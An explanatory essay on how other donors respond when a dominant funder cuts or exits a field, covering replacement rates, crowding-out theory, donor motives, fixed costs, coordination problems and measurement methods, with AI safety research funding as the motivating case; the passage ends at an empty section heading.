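# When a major funder cuts back: do other donors replace the money?

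## What does it mean for one funder's money to displace another's?

Charities, research fields and public services often get money from several sources, including governments, foundations, companies and individual donors. Each funder may consider what the others give before deciding how much to contribute. Economists study this as "crowding out", and have mostly asked whether a government grant to a charity leads private donors to give less. There is much less research on what other donors do when a large funder cuts back. The answer matters for AI safety research, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, because one philanthropic source supplies about half or more of that field's outside money.

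Suppose a field has a budget of $100m a year, with $50m from one foundation and $50m from all other donors combined. The foundation then cuts its gift by $25m. The other donors might replace all of that money, half of it, or none. Or they might become alarmed and withdraw $5m of their own.

| Replacement rate | Change in others' giving | Others' giving | Field's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$25m | $75m | $100m |
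| 0.5 | +$12.5m | $62.5m | $87.5m |
| 0 | none | $50m | $75m |
| −0.2 | −$5m | $45m | $70m |

The replacement rate is the extra giving by others that a cut causes, divided by the cut:

replacement rate = (what others give after the cut − what they would have given without it) ÷ the cut

The field's budget ends up lower by (1 − replacement rate) × the cut. The replacement rate is hard to measure because it depends on what other donors would have given without the cut. Suppose one funder cuts $25m and the other donors raise their giving from $50m to $60m the following year. That looks like a rate of 0.4. But if they were already on course to give $55m, the cut caused only $5m of the rise and the true rate is 0.2. Nobody can observe the $55m, so researchers have to estimate it.

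Donors may also have to increase their giving by very different proportions to achieve the same rate. To replace the $25m in full, donors who now give $50m must give 50% more. If the foundation had supplied $80m of the $100m and then halved its gift, the others would have to triple theirs, from $20m to $60m. A dominant funder is one large enough that its cut changes the budget of the whole field. A retrenchment is a large and lasting reduction in its giving, and an exit is a complete one.

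### Increases and cuts

The older terms, crowding out and crowding in, describe how other funders react when one funder gives more. Crowding out means they give less in response, and crowding in means they give more. Displacement is the general term for one source of money reducing or diverting another.

In the simplest theory, private donors offset a cut in government funding just as they offset an increase. The labour economics institute IZA, in *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, defines perfect crowding out as private spending falling by a dollar for each extra dollar of government spending and rising by a dollar for each dollar cut. The economist James Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, explains that this assumes donors care only about their own consumption and the charity's capacity to spend, so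 they don't mind whose money the charity uses. Real donors have other motives too, and those can weaken or reverse the response.

If a study finds that each new grant dollar drove out 50 cents of other giving, there are still reasons to doubt that the replacement rate for a cut would also be 0.5. A donor who left when the big grant arrived may since have promised the money to another cause. The charity may have let its fundraisers go. Other donors may take a cut as bad news about the field, whatever the funder's reason for it.

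Health aid is one of the few areas in which researchers have estimated the effects of funding increases and decreases separately. The other funder here is the government that receives the aid, which may spend less of its own money on health as a result. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed to Fully Measure the Displacement Effects*, cited their group's earlier estimate that each $1 of aid reduced a government's own health spending by $0.46, and warned that nobody knew whether governments restored the money at the same rate when aid fell. Dieleman and Hanlon (2014), in *Measuring the Displacement and Replacement of Government Health Expenditure*, used data on 119 countries over 16 years and found that a $1 increase in aid lowered a government's own health spending by $0.62. They detected no effect from a $1 decrease, but the 90% interval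 ran from −$0.67 to $1.17, a range that includes both full replacement of the lost aid and governments cutting their own health spending too.

If the rate really is 0.62 for increases and zero for cuts, however, a temporary increase would leave the $100m field smaller. When the foundation raises its gift from $50m to $75m, other donors reduce theirs from $50m to $34.5m, and they don't restore the money when the foundation returns to $50m. The field ends with $84.5m. Dieleman and Hanlon attributed a broadly similar loss to erratic aid. They estimated that irregular payments had reduced total government spending by $96.9 billion, with an interval that starts barely above zero.

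Evidence from other public budgets is mixed. In the United States, Gamkhar and Oates (1996), in *Asymmetries in the Response to Increases and Decreases in Intergovernmental Grants*, found that state and local spending fell after federal cuts by about as much as it had risen after federal increases. *Assymetric Flypaper Effects*, a conference paper on 180 school districts in Georgia, describes two ways this symmetry can fail. Local governments may replace the lost grant, or their spending may fall by more than it had grown. The paper's preliminary finding was that the districts did not replace federal stimulus money as it ran out.

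Some of the disagreement may arise because studies cover different lengths of time. Helm and Stuhler, in *The Dynamic Response of Municipal Budgets to Revenue Shocks*, followed German municipalities after census corrections had changed the grants they received. Municipalities adjusted their spending within five years after a gain and more quickly after a loss, but the long-run response was the same size in both cases. A study that stopped after two years could have reported an asymmetry that later vanished. All of this evidence concerns governments adjusting their own budgets, and foundations have neither voters nor tax rates. The evidence therefore gives reason to doubt that other donors replace a cut to the same extent that they pull back after an increase, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much they would replace.

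### Who responds

A single replacement rate combines the reactions of donors in very different positions. Other institutional funders, meaning foundations, public agencies and companies, can move large sums with one decision and may matter most in a small field, but researchers know least about them. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking note in *Crowding-out or crowding-in* that many studies examine government grants and private donations, but few examine how households, foundations, businesses and governments affect one another. They also doubt that looking for "the" crowding-out effect is useful, because it varies so much between settings.

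In one of the exceptions, *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, Andreoni and Payne used records from more than 6,000 charities and found that government grants left the amount individuals gave largely unchanged. Part of the crowding out came from other charities, which gave less to the charity with the grant. Private giving can also affect government funding, and *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* models governments that adjust their funding to what private donors give.

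Individual donors may not react to a funding cut because they don't know about it. De Wit and colleagues cite several studies which found that donors know very little about how much government money an organisation receives. Such donors are unlikely to notice the loss of a grant unless the grantee tells them.

The grantee's own fundraising therefore matters. According to NBER's *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011), a summary of Andreoni and Payne's work on American charities, each $1,000 of government grants led a charity to spend $141 less on fundraising, which reduced its donations by about $757. The donors' direct response to the grants was to give slightly more, by $41. So a study can find heavy crowding out because the charity has cut its fundraising, even though hardly any donor has decided to give less.

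Those figures come from grants received. Evidence from a cut suggests that the same mechanism works in reverse. In the mid-1990s Congress cut the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts, the US government's arts funder, by 40%. Dokko (2008), in *Does the NEA Crowd Out Private Charitable Contributions to the Arts?*, estimated that private gifts to arts organisations rose by 60 cents to a dollar for each dollar of grants lost. But the organisations also spent about 25 cents more on fundraising, which left them with roughly 80 cents net. A replacement rate can therefore be measured before or after fundraising costs, and only the money left after those costs can fund the organisations' work.

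Grantees do not always manage to replace lost funding with other income. De Wit and colleagues describe research by Schubert and Boenigk on German nonprofits, in which a decline in government funding started a "starvation cycle" that made it harder and harder for the organisations to bring in other income. Fundraising costs money, and an organisation that has just lost a grant has less to spend on it.

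### One organisation, one field, all giving

The replacement rate can differ between a single grantee and its field, because a donor may fund one grantee by cutting another. Suppose a laboratory in the $100m field loses a $2m grant, and a family foundation gives it $2m instead. The replacement rate for the laboratory is 1. But if the foundation took that $2m from a second laboratory in the same field, the rate for the field is 0, since the second laboratory is now short by $2m.

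The same thing can happen between causes. If donors to a neighbouring cause move $25m into the field after the foundation's cut, the field is back at $100m, a replacement rate of 1. But the neighbouring cause has lost $25m, and the donors' total giving has not changed. The replacement rate across all giving is above zero only if donors give money they would otherwise have spent on themselves or left invested.

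It also matters what the foundation does with the $25m it no longer gives to the field. If it spends the money on another cause, total giving holds steady even though the field's funding has shrunk. Whether that is a loss depends on how good the other cause is. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about health aid, noting that a government that moves its own money from health to education may still do some good with it. They add that there is hardly any data to trace such money.

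Dokko's estimate measures how gifts to arts organisations changed as their grants fell, but not how those changes affected other charities. That is all someone running a theatre needs to know, but someone who cares about charitable giving as a whole would also want to know which gifts the theatre's new donors stopped making.

The same donors may also have given early instead of giving more. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022), in *Lift and Shift*, studied major fundraising appeals rather than funding cuts. Donations to the charities making the appeals rose and did not fall back later. Donations to other charities also rose, but then dropped below their usual level because donors had only given sooner. A rescue campaign after a funding cut could, for the same reason, raise donations in the first year and leave them below their usual level in the second.

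### Funging

Donors who try to compare charities informally call part of this problem "funging", which happens when a gift frees another donor to spend the same amount elsewhere. Suppose a laboratory needs $100,000 and a foundation plans to provide all of it. If a private donor gives the laboratory $10,000, the foundation provides $90,000 and gives the remaining $10,000 to the next grantee on its list. The laboratory still receives $100,000, as it would have without the donor's gift. The donor has in effect funded the next grantee, probably without knowing which one it was.

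Guesses about funging can change how good a programme looks. GiveWell, which directs donations to global health programmes, gives the example of preventive malaria medicine for children in *The fungibility question*. It estimates a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay in its place in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. Partly for that reason, it rates the programme at about 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto but only about 11 times in Togo. If the other funder would pay either everything or nothing, these probabilities are also the expected replacement rates if GiveWell withdrew. GiveWell staff concede that the probabilities are subjective guesses, though they have sometimes checked whether programmes they turned down found money elsewhere.

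### Dollars and work

Even a replacement rate of 1 does not mean that the same work continues, because new donors have their own preferences. Dokko points out that the National Endowment for the Arts set rules for how organisations could spend its grants, while private donors rarely do. If an orchestra loses a grant for a concert series and receives an equal sum in unrestricted gifts, it may spend the new money on administrators' salaries. Its accounts would show full replacement, but the concerts might not happen. Similarly, a new research funder may support the same laboratory but want it to study something else.

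The money may also come too late. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) compared laboratories whose R01, the standard US National Institutes of Health grant for biomedical laboratories, was renewed on time with those whose renewal money arrived more than 30 days late. These gaps were temporary and far milder than a lasting cut. Even so, people in affected laboratories that relied on a single R01 became 3 percentage points more likely to drop out of US employment, an increase of about 40%, and the effect lasted at least five years. About half of those who dropped out appear to have left the country.

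Graduate students and postdocs bore most of this, while faculty kept their jobs. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had started a new job before the money came. Laboratories with several R01s showed no effect on employment, presumably because they could pay people from another grant in the meantime. Delays of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that much of the harm happens in the first weeks.

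A grantee that has lost its main funder for good usually needs longer than that to find a new one. Some funders therefore end their support with a tie-off grant, a final grant meant to give the grantee time to find other support while it can still pay its staff.

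## Why might other donors step in, hold steady or leave too?

Whether a grantee finds new support before its tie-off grant runs out depends largely on why other donors give. A donor who cares about the field's total budget has a reason to give more when that budget falls. A donor who gives for the satisfaction of giving has little reason to change the amount, and one who trusted the departing funder's judgement may leave too. Economists have modelled all three kinds of donor on the assumption that a cut has the opposite effect of an increase, but most of the evidence for these models comes from increases or laboratory games.

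### The neutrality result

In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone who values it, whoever paid for it. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that if several people already pay for a public good, moving income from one of them to another leaves the total they give unchanged. If two donors each give a field $10m and $3m of income then moves from one to the other, the donor who lost income gives $7m, the other gives $13m, and the field still has $20m. Both spend as much on everything else as before. This holds even if the donors have different tastes or are not equally generous with extra income.

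In the proof, each donor weighs their spending on other things against the field's total funding, so at given prices that total determines how much they spend on other things. Adding up all the donors' budgets then gives an equation that includes their incomes only as a combined sum, which a transfer between donors doesn't change.

*A Positive Model of Private Charity and Public Transfers* (Roberts, 1984) applied the same reasoning to governments. If the government taxes a donor $100 and gives it to a cause the donor already supports, the donor can restore the outcome they preferred by giving $100 less. When every donor does this, public money displaces private money dollar for dollar. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that only small transfers leave the total unchanged, because larger ones change who contributes.

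The neutrality result also applies to cuts. Under its strict conditions, if a government cuts a $5m grant and returns the money to the donors who paid the tax, they will give the $5m themselves, which is a replacement rate of 1. A large funder's withdrawal does not meet most of these conditions.

One condition is that the funder's money comes from the other donors. But a foundation that cuts its grants doesn't pass the savings on to the field's other donors, and a government may pass them on to taxpayers who never gave to the cause.

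Neutrality also requires that each person affected already gives more than the amount of the change. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, point out that neutrality ends once anyone's tax exceeds what that person would have given voluntarily. They consider this limit important because voluntary giving in a large economy falls far short of what would be best for everyone, so a government that wanted to supply the rest would have to tax people beyond that limit.

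Warr's proof covers only one public good. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe how later economists extended it to several, as long as some donors link them by giving to more than one. Suppose Ann supports cause A, Carla supports cause B, and Ben supports both. If income moves from Ann to Carla, Ann gives less to A, Ben moves money from B to A, and Carla makes up the difference in B. After a cut, a donor like Ben could therefore move money into the affected field, and people who have never funded that field could replace what he took from elsewhere, but without such a donor the shortage stays in that field.

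Donors also need to know what others are giving, but de Wit and colleagues' review suggests they rarely do. The economists Barbieri and Malueg show that when donors hold private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

A laboratory experiment, *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, tested Warr's theorem by unexpectedly moving income between members of a group. The group's total contribution didn't change, as the theorem predicts, but individuals adjusted their own contributions by less than it predicts. These errors could cancel out because some people had gained income and others had lost it. After a funder's cut, all the donors who respond have to give more to replace the money. If they all increase their giving by too little, the errors don't cancel out and the replacement rate falls.

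### Nine donors and an outside funder

A small model shows what happens when the money comes from someone other than the donors. Nine donors have $10m each. Each gives g to the field and keeps 10 − g for other purposes. An outside funder gives T, so the field's total budget is G = T + 9g. Each donor takes the others' gifts as given and chooses g to make this as large as possible:

(10 − g) × G

Giving a little more raises G but lowers 10 − g, and the best choice makes the two equal. Setting 10 − g = T + 9g gives g = 1 − 0.1T. So g falls to zero when T reaches $10m, and it stays there for any larger T because donors can't take money out of the field.

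| Outside funder gives | Each donor gives | All nine give | Field's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | 0 | 0 | $20m |
| $10m | 0 | 0 | $10m |
| $5m | $0.5m | $4.5m | $9.5m |
| 0 | $1m | $9m | $9m |

When the outside funder cuts its gift from $5m to zero, the nine donors raise their giving by $4.5m, a replacement rate of 0.9. The rate is below 1 because the outside gift was a windfall, and the donors spread its loss between the field and their other spending. If the government had instead funded the $5m gift by taxing the nine donors equally, then ended the gift and returned the money to them, the rate would be 1 and the field would have $9m either way.

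The rate also depends on how many other donors there are. With n identical remaining donors, the rate is n ÷ (n + 1), so one donor would replace half of the $5m and three would replace three quarters.

The result is very different for a larger funder. If it cuts its giving from $20m to $10m, other donors replace none of the money, because the field still has as much as they want it to have. If it leaves altogether, they give $9m, a replacement rate of 0.45. So a dominant funder may have pushed other donors out entirely. If it has, they won't replace its first cuts and will return only after deeper ones.

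This makes estimates from increases hard to apply to cuts. In the model, a researcher who watched the funder grow from nothing to $5m would find crowding out of 0.9. Someone who applied that figure to the cut from $20m to $10m would expect other donors to add $9m, but they would add nothing. A researcher who watched the funder grow from $10m to $20m would find no crowding out, and would wrongly expect other donors to add nothing if the funder left entirely.

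Real donors differ in size, so they wouldn't all stop giving at once. In this model, each donor gives the amount, if any, by which their own budget exceeds the field's total. Donors with smaller budgets therefore stop first as the outside funder grows, and return last after a cut. A field can still have some other donors after many have dropped out.

Roberts thought something like this had happened to private poor relief in the United States. In 120 urban areas, private relief fell from $71.6m in 1932 to $14.5m in 1935, in 1929 dollars, while public relief rose from $315m to more than $1 billion. One of New York's two largest private charities, the Association for Improving the Condition of the Poor, moved from material relief towards health work and counselling, and in 1939 merged with the other. This evidence comes from an increase in public relief. It also suggests that private relief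 might not easily return after a later cut, because the charities that had once handed it out were by then doing other work. The model leaves out this difficulty.

If donors care about the total, those who know about a cut should give more, while those who don't should give the same amount as before. Former donors should return after a deep cut but not after a shallow one. A researcher could also check whether the new money goes to the grantees that lost the most, since donors who care about the total have no reason to give more to grantees that lost nothing.

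### Donors who enjoy giving

Many people give to large national charities, which is not what we would expect if donors cared only about the total given. Andreoni's *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988) showed that, under that assumption, the share of possible donors who give anything shrinks towards zero as their number grows, because everyone else leaves the giving to the richest. Bernheim's *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) likewise called the theory's implications untenable and concluded that economists needed to look again at why people give.

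Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, proposed that donors also get something from their own gift, such as relief from guilt or social pressure, or a "warm glow". Other people's gifts can't provide that, so donors don't treat them as interchangeable with their own. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) describe a similar case, in which a donor benefits more from their own contribution than from other people's because they are closer to it. A foundation that funds the kind of research it prefers may be in that position.

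Maximising (10 − g) × G is the same as maximising ln(10 − g) + ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. To add warm glow to the model, include a term for the donor's own gift:

ln(10 − g) + ln G + ln g

Each donor's best gift, g, now satisfies 1/(10 − g) = 1/G + 1/g. With no outside funder, each donor gives 100/19, or about $5.26m, and the nine together give $47.37m. When the outside funder gives $5m, the condition becomes 19g² − 90g − 50 = 0, so each donor gives about $5.24m and the nine together give $47.15m. If the outside funder withdraws its $5m, the nine donors therefore give only about $0.22m more in total, a replacement rate of 0.04.

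These donors give more than half of their money mainly for their own satisfaction, and the cut barely affects that giving. Each would give at least $5m, however large the outside funder became.

The result depends heavily on how much warm glow matters. The table compares the original model with two versions of the new one. In the "weak" version, the warm-glow term has a tenth of the weight of the other terms.

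| Cut in the outside funder's gift | No warm glow | Weak warm glow | Strong warm glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m to 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| $20m to $10m | 0 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| $20m to 0 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Warm glow usually lowers the replacement rate, but it raises the rate when the big funder cuts from $20m to $10m. The funder never drove away the donors who feel warm glow, so they can still respond to the cut.

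Laboratory games suggest that real motives fall in between. De Wit and colleagues report that participants forced to contribute an extra dollar cut their voluntary contributions by 64 cents on average, with a 95% interval of 58 to 70 cents. The forced dollar comes out of the participants' own money, so people who cared only about the total would cut their gifts by the full dollar. This too is a response to an increase, and the games probably overstate it because they involve few other donors and the experimenters tell everyone plainly what is happening.

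De Wit and colleagues also object that "warm glow" covers too many things, including habit, duty and reputation. Each could make donors ignore an increase in someone else's giving, but their effects after a cut may differ. Someone who gives out of habit will probably keep giving the same amount. A donor who wants a good reputation might give a lot if rescuing a famous laboratory brings more credit than an ordinary grant.

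Warm glow and ignorance of the cut are easy to confuse because both leave gifts unchanged. Researchers can separate them by telling a randomly chosen half of the donors about the cut. If the informed donors give no more than the others, ignorance can't be the explanation.

### The lead donor's signal

Both versions of the model assume that a cut doesn't change what donors think of the field. But many donors can't judge a research programme for themselves, and may take a large foundation's support as evidence that it is good.

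Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, used this idea to explain why fundraisers announce large gifts. According to standard theory, they should keep these gifts quiet, because donors give less when they know someone else has given. Vesterlund suggested that an announcement can still help if it reveals the charity's quality. Andreoni (2019) explains that neither the charity nor a donor who knows it well can convince others just by saying it is good, because both would benefit from exaggerating. A large enough gift is more convincing, and winning a government grant can have the same effect.

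In an experiment in *Why Announce Leadership Contributions?*, only the first donor knew how valuable a public good was. The other participants copied the first contribution, as the first donor expected. They may have been repaying the first donor's generosity, but the paper argues that they more likely took the gift as a sign of the good's value.

This research is about gifts that a lead donor makes. When the donor stops giving, what followers learn depends on why they think it stopped. Suppose they are 80% confident that a field is useful, and they believe the lead donor, a foundation, would leave 10% of useful fields and 60% of useless ones. Out of 100 such fields, it would leave 8 of the 80 useful ones and 12 of the 20 useless ones. After an exit, the followers' confidence should therefore fall to 8 in 20, or 40%. But if the foundation has lost its endowment and would have left either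 kind of field, they learn nothing from the exit and should stay at 80%.

In the nine-donor model without warm glow, a loss of confidence in the field can undo almost all of the replacement, even though the donors still see that the field needs money. If the weight on ln G falls in proportion to the donors' confidence, then after the cut from $5m to zero, a fall in confidence from 80% to 40% lowers the replacement rate from 0.9 to about 0.05. If confidence falls to 32%, the rate is −0.13, meaning the other donors give less than they did before the cut.

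A funder's exit may matter more to some grantees than to others. De Wit and colleagues cite Heutel's finding that government funding and private donations were more strongly and positively related among younger charities, which the public knows less about. This correlation across charities doesn't show what happens after a cut. But if donors treat an exit as a signal, they should leave new organisations more often than established ones. They should also react less when the funder's reason has nothing to do with the field, and donors who do their own assessments should mostly stay.

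Other donors could also leave because they feel released from an obligation. Faias and colleagues describe the economist Robert Sugden's theory that people feel bound to contribute only if others contribute what is expected of them. If so, a cut could lead other donors to give less even if their opinion of the field hasn't changed. Explaining that the funder had lost its endowment would reassure donors who had taken its exit as a bad sign about the field, but might not persuade those who give only when others do.

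### Fixed costs and closures

Donors may also leave because the remaining money can't keep an organisation open. Suppose a laboratory needs at least $6m a year to operate. A dominant funder gives it $5m and six smaller foundations give $0.5m each, for a total of $8m. If the dominant funder leaves, the foundations can save the laboratory only by all doubling their gifts to $1m, the most each can afford.

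If each foundation expects the others to give $1m, and thinks the laboratory is worth more than that, all six will pay. The laboratory survives on $6m and the replacement rate is 0.6. But if each expects the others to hold back, its own $1m would achieve nothing. All six withdraw, the laboratory loses another $3m and closes, and the rate is −0.6. Only the foundations' expectations differ between the two cases, not their budgets or preferences. If the six give their $3m to other laboratories in the field instead, the rate for the whole field is 0.

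Economists developed this theory to explain fundraising for new buildings and other large projects. Andreoni writes that when no single donor can pay a project's fixed costs, it is always possible that nobody gives. Fundraisers typically deal with this by raising about 30% of the money from a few large donors before they announce the campaign. *Seeds to Succeed*, by Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund, likewise describes how donors can end up with no project unless a large initial gift reassures them. A dominant funder's yearly grant may reassure other donors to an existing organisation in the same way, and the funder's exit would remove that reassurance.

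If other donors leave because a grantee has fallen below the minimum funding it needs, departures should rise sharply at that threshold. For example, a laboratory might keep all its other donors after losing 20% of its budget but lose them all after losing 40%. Researchers could test this by comparing grantees that lost similar shares of their income but ended up just above or just below their minimums. If donors were leaving because of the lead donor's signal, they would also leave laboratories that still had plenty of money.

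### Shocks that hit every funder

Other donors may cut their giving at the same time as the dominant funder without reacting to it. If share prices fall, many foundations' endowments shrink at once. A scandal can also lead everyone who funds a field to give less.

Suppose a foundation cuts its gift by $25m during a market crash and other donors' giving falls from $50m to $45m. The replacement rate appears to be −0.2. But if the crash alone would have reduced the other donors' giving to $40m, the cut led them to give $5m more than they otherwise would have, so the true rate is 0.2.

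A shock can also lead both governments and private donors to give more. Andreoni gives the example of a natural disaster, after which both want to give more to the Red Cross, so the government's giving seems to have caused the rise in private donations. Roberts's figures for the Depression show a similar pattern before private relief collapsed. Between 1930 and 1932, public relief in the 120 urban areas rose from $56m to $315m and private relief from $11m to $72m, presumably because far more people needed help.

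Hard times don't always make donors give less. Roberts notes that in the depression of 1890–94, public transfers in New York City grew by only 15% while spending by the Association for Improving the Condition of the Poor quadrupled. According to Econlib, an economics website, private charity typically surged in bad times before the Great Depression. Those downturns increased the need for charity, but donors to research may have less reason to give more in a recession.

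The best evidence of a shared shock would come from causes the dominant funder never supported. If other donors cut their giving to those causes too, the funder's exit probably wasn't the reason. Donors also can't have been responding to the exit if they cut back before they could have known about it.

### How the grantee responds

In practice, a grantee that loses funding often has to ask other donors for help, whereas in these models donors notice the cut and decide for themselves how to respond. Andreoni argues that many charities set an annual funding target and more or less stop fundraising once they reach it, even if another dollar spent on fundraising would bring in more than a dollar. Watchdog groups encourage this by rating charities on how little they spend on fundraising for each dollar they raise.

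A charity that was holding back in this way can respond to a loss by fundraising more. Suppose it has a $3m target and a $2m grant, so it stops after raising $1m. Without the grant, it has to keep fundraising and may reach people who would have given earlier if it had asked them. De Wit and colleagues report that Andreoni and Payne found that charities in the United States and Canada do increase their fundraising when government support falls. Donors can therefore replace part of a cut without knowing about it.

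Seeking other donors takes staff, and the previous funder may have discouraged the grantee from hiring them. De Wit and colleagues describe how funders press nonprofits to keep overheads low. Nonprofits then spend too little on fundraising and administration, which leads funders to expect low overheads in future. A research group that has relied on one foundation for years may have nobody who has ever written to another donor.

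Researchers could test whether the grantee's own fundraising brings in the replacement money. If it does, the grantee's fundraising spending should rise before the gifts arrive, and the new money should come mostly from people it contacted. Grantees with fundraising staff should also recover more than similar grantees without any. If other donors give just as much to grantees that never asked them for money, they are responding to the cut itself.

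### Waiting for someone else to pay

Large funders usually know about the cut. Each may want the grantee to survive, but would prefer that someone else pay.

Suppose a laboratory needs a $4m rescue grant, and two foundations each value its survival at $6m. Either could pay the full amount. If only one pays, it comes out $2m ahead and the other comes out $6m ahead. If both offer, they split the cost and each comes out $4m ahead. If both wait, the laboratory closes and neither gains anything.

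There is an outcome in which one foundation always pays, perhaps because everyone knows it would never let the laboratory close. The other foundation then never has to. The departing dominant funder may have played that role, and the remaining funders may have no settled idea of who should take over. If the two behave alike and neither can predict the other, each offers with probability p such that offering and waiting are equally attractive:

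4p + 2(1 − p) = 6p

This gives p = ½, so the chance that neither offers is ¼, even though each would rather pay the whole $4m than see the laboratory close. With a third foundation that has the same preferences, each becomes more likely to rely on the others, and the chance that nobody offers rises to about 34%.

What a grantee tells funders about each other's gifts can affect their giving. Shi, Fabrizi and Lippert (2025), in *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, study two donors who can choose when and how much to give. If the fundraiser keeps gifts secret, donors who care little about the good have the least reason to leave the giving to the other donor, but if it reveals gifts as they arrive, the donors who care most have the least reason to do so. So a grantee needs some idea of how much each funder values its work before deciding whether to publicise an early pledge.

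If each funder is waiting for another to pay, help should come late, shortly before the grantee runs out of money. If staff have started looking for other jobs by then, the grantee may already have lost people it needs. A tie-off grant pays for staff during the wait, but it may also let other funders put off their decision. How funders react once one of them commits can also show why they were holding back. Those who were waiting for someone else to pay will lose interest, while those who wanted a lead donor's judgement will be more likely to give.

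Conditional pledges can help with both waiting and fixed costs. Kling, in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*, quotes an example from the economist Alex Tabarrok, in which something costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. All ten would be better off if each paid $80. Under Tabarrok's "dominant assurance contract", an organiser promises to go ahead only if enough people pay, and otherwise to return their money with a bonus. People who expect the campaign to fail then have a reason to join it. But a grantee that has just lost its main funder may not have the money for the bonus.

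## How is displacement measured, and how can the measures mislead?

To find out whether other donors rescue a grantee, wait for each other or leave, researchers have to estimate what those donors would have given without the cut. They might base the estimate on the previous year's giving, a similar charity or another field, and any error in it carries over into the measured response. Most crowding-out studies measure responses to increases in funding, and a funder's exit creates extra measurement problems.

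### Totals before and after

The simplest method compares other donors' giving before and after a cut. It assumes that their giving would have stayed the same without the cut. If a funder withdraws $10m from a field and other donors' giving rises from $20m to $26m, the replacement rate appears to be 60%. But if $4m of that rise would have happened anyway, perhaps because donors had already pledged it, the cut caused only $2m of the rise and the true rate is 20%.

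Small errors in forecasting other donors' giving can change the estimated rate a lot. If other donors give about $20m, a 5% error is $1m, which moves the estimated rate for a $10m cut by 0.1. If they give $100m, the same 5% error moves it by 0.5. Totals are therefore more useful when the departing funder was large compared with the other donors combined. They capture replacement across the whole field if the records cover all of its donors.

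### Panel regressions

A panel regression uses data on many organisations over several years to test whether each one's donations fall when its grants rise. Researchers usually include "fixed effects", a separate constant for each organisation. Without them, a charity that attracts both grants and donations because it is famous could look like evidence that grants bring in donations ("crowding in").

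Leaving out fixed effects can change the conclusion. Murray's group had estimated how far health aid displaces governments' own health spending. In 2012, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid published a reanalysis arguing that a few outliers and questionable data had produced that estimate. They withdrew the reanalysis within two months because their table came from a regression without fixed effects (Batniji and Bendavid 2012, *Retraction*). When they included fixed effects, the displacement they found was similar in size to the original estimate.

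Comparisons between countries at a single time can't use fixed effects. *Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?* (De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 countries and found no link between government spending on a field and the amount people gave to it. The summary concludes that private giving is unlikely to replace public funding cuts, but the study didn't follow donors through a cut. Countries also differ in wealth, religion and culture, which can affect both public spending and giving. According to IZA, studies that compare countries usually find hardly any crowding out of volunteering, while one that followed 24 countries from 1981 to 2000 found that people volunteered less when social spending rose.

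Fixed effects only remove lasting differences between charities, so they don't help when a charity's circumstances change. Suppose each grant dollar reduces donations by 50 cents. After a disaster, the government gives a charity $10m in grants, and donors would have given $8m more without the grants. The grants reduce donations by $5m, so donations rise by only $3m. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that each grant dollar had brought in another 30 cents in donations.

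The same mistake can make it look as if a cut caused donors to give less. If need eases, the government might cut $10m and donors might plan to give $8m less. The cut then leads donors to give $5m more than they had planned, so donations fall by $3m. The true replacement rate is 0.5, but the apparent rate is −0.3.

A panel regression estimates the average replacement rate across individual organisations, or across countries in studies of aid. Most assume that the rate is the same for increases and decreases in funding, which a study of cuts needs to test. Dieleman and Hanlon avoided this by estimating the two separately. An average can also hide very different responses. In *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, Batniji and Bendavid (2013) looked at individual countries in the data from Murray's group and found that some governments spent less of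 their own money on health as aid rose, while others spent the same or more. They warned that poor data might explain some of these differences.

### Instrumental variables

To deal with omitted need, researchers look for an "instrumental variable", something that changes a charity's grants but can't affect its donations in any other way. They then use only the changes in grants that the instrument predicts.

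In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) studied about 8,000 American charities. In an ordinary panel regression, an extra grant dollar appeared to raise donations by 2.5 cents. They then used the seniority of each state's members of Congress as an instrument for grants, because powerful politicians may influence where federal money goes. With this instrument, donations fell by about 76 cents per extra grant dollar. An earlier study by Payne found a similar change, from no crowding out to about 50%.

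The 76-cent estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 18 cents to $1.34. The instrument also predicts grants only weakly, with an F-statistic (a standard measure of instrument strength) of 7.13, when economists often look for at least 10. Andreoni and Payne used a method designed for weak instruments, and two other methods gave almost the same answer. But the estimate fell to 55 cents when they left out crime and legal charities and rose to $1.26 when they added environmental ones, although neither change was statistically significant.

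It is also unclear why the instrument works. Charities in states with more senior representatives received smaller grants. Andreoni and Payne suggest that senior politicians may instead send money directly to individuals or to government-run services. If donors also respond to that spending, seniority affects donations through a route other than grants. The regressions control for state-level spending on Medicare, Medicaid and income support, which should remove part of this problem.

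IZA describes a study of nineteenth-century England that used each county's distance from London as an instrument for poor relief. Counties near the capital paid more relief to stop labourers from moving there, but they may also have had richer donors, which raises similar doubts about this instrument.

This method measures how donations respond to the particular grants that the instrument affects, including any effect that comes through changes in the charity's fundraising. To study a foundation's exit, a researcher would need something that forced the foundation to cut its grants but had no direct effect on other donors. The collapse of the company whose shares made up its endowment might qualify, as long as the field's other donors didn't own those shares too.

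### Narrow wins and losses

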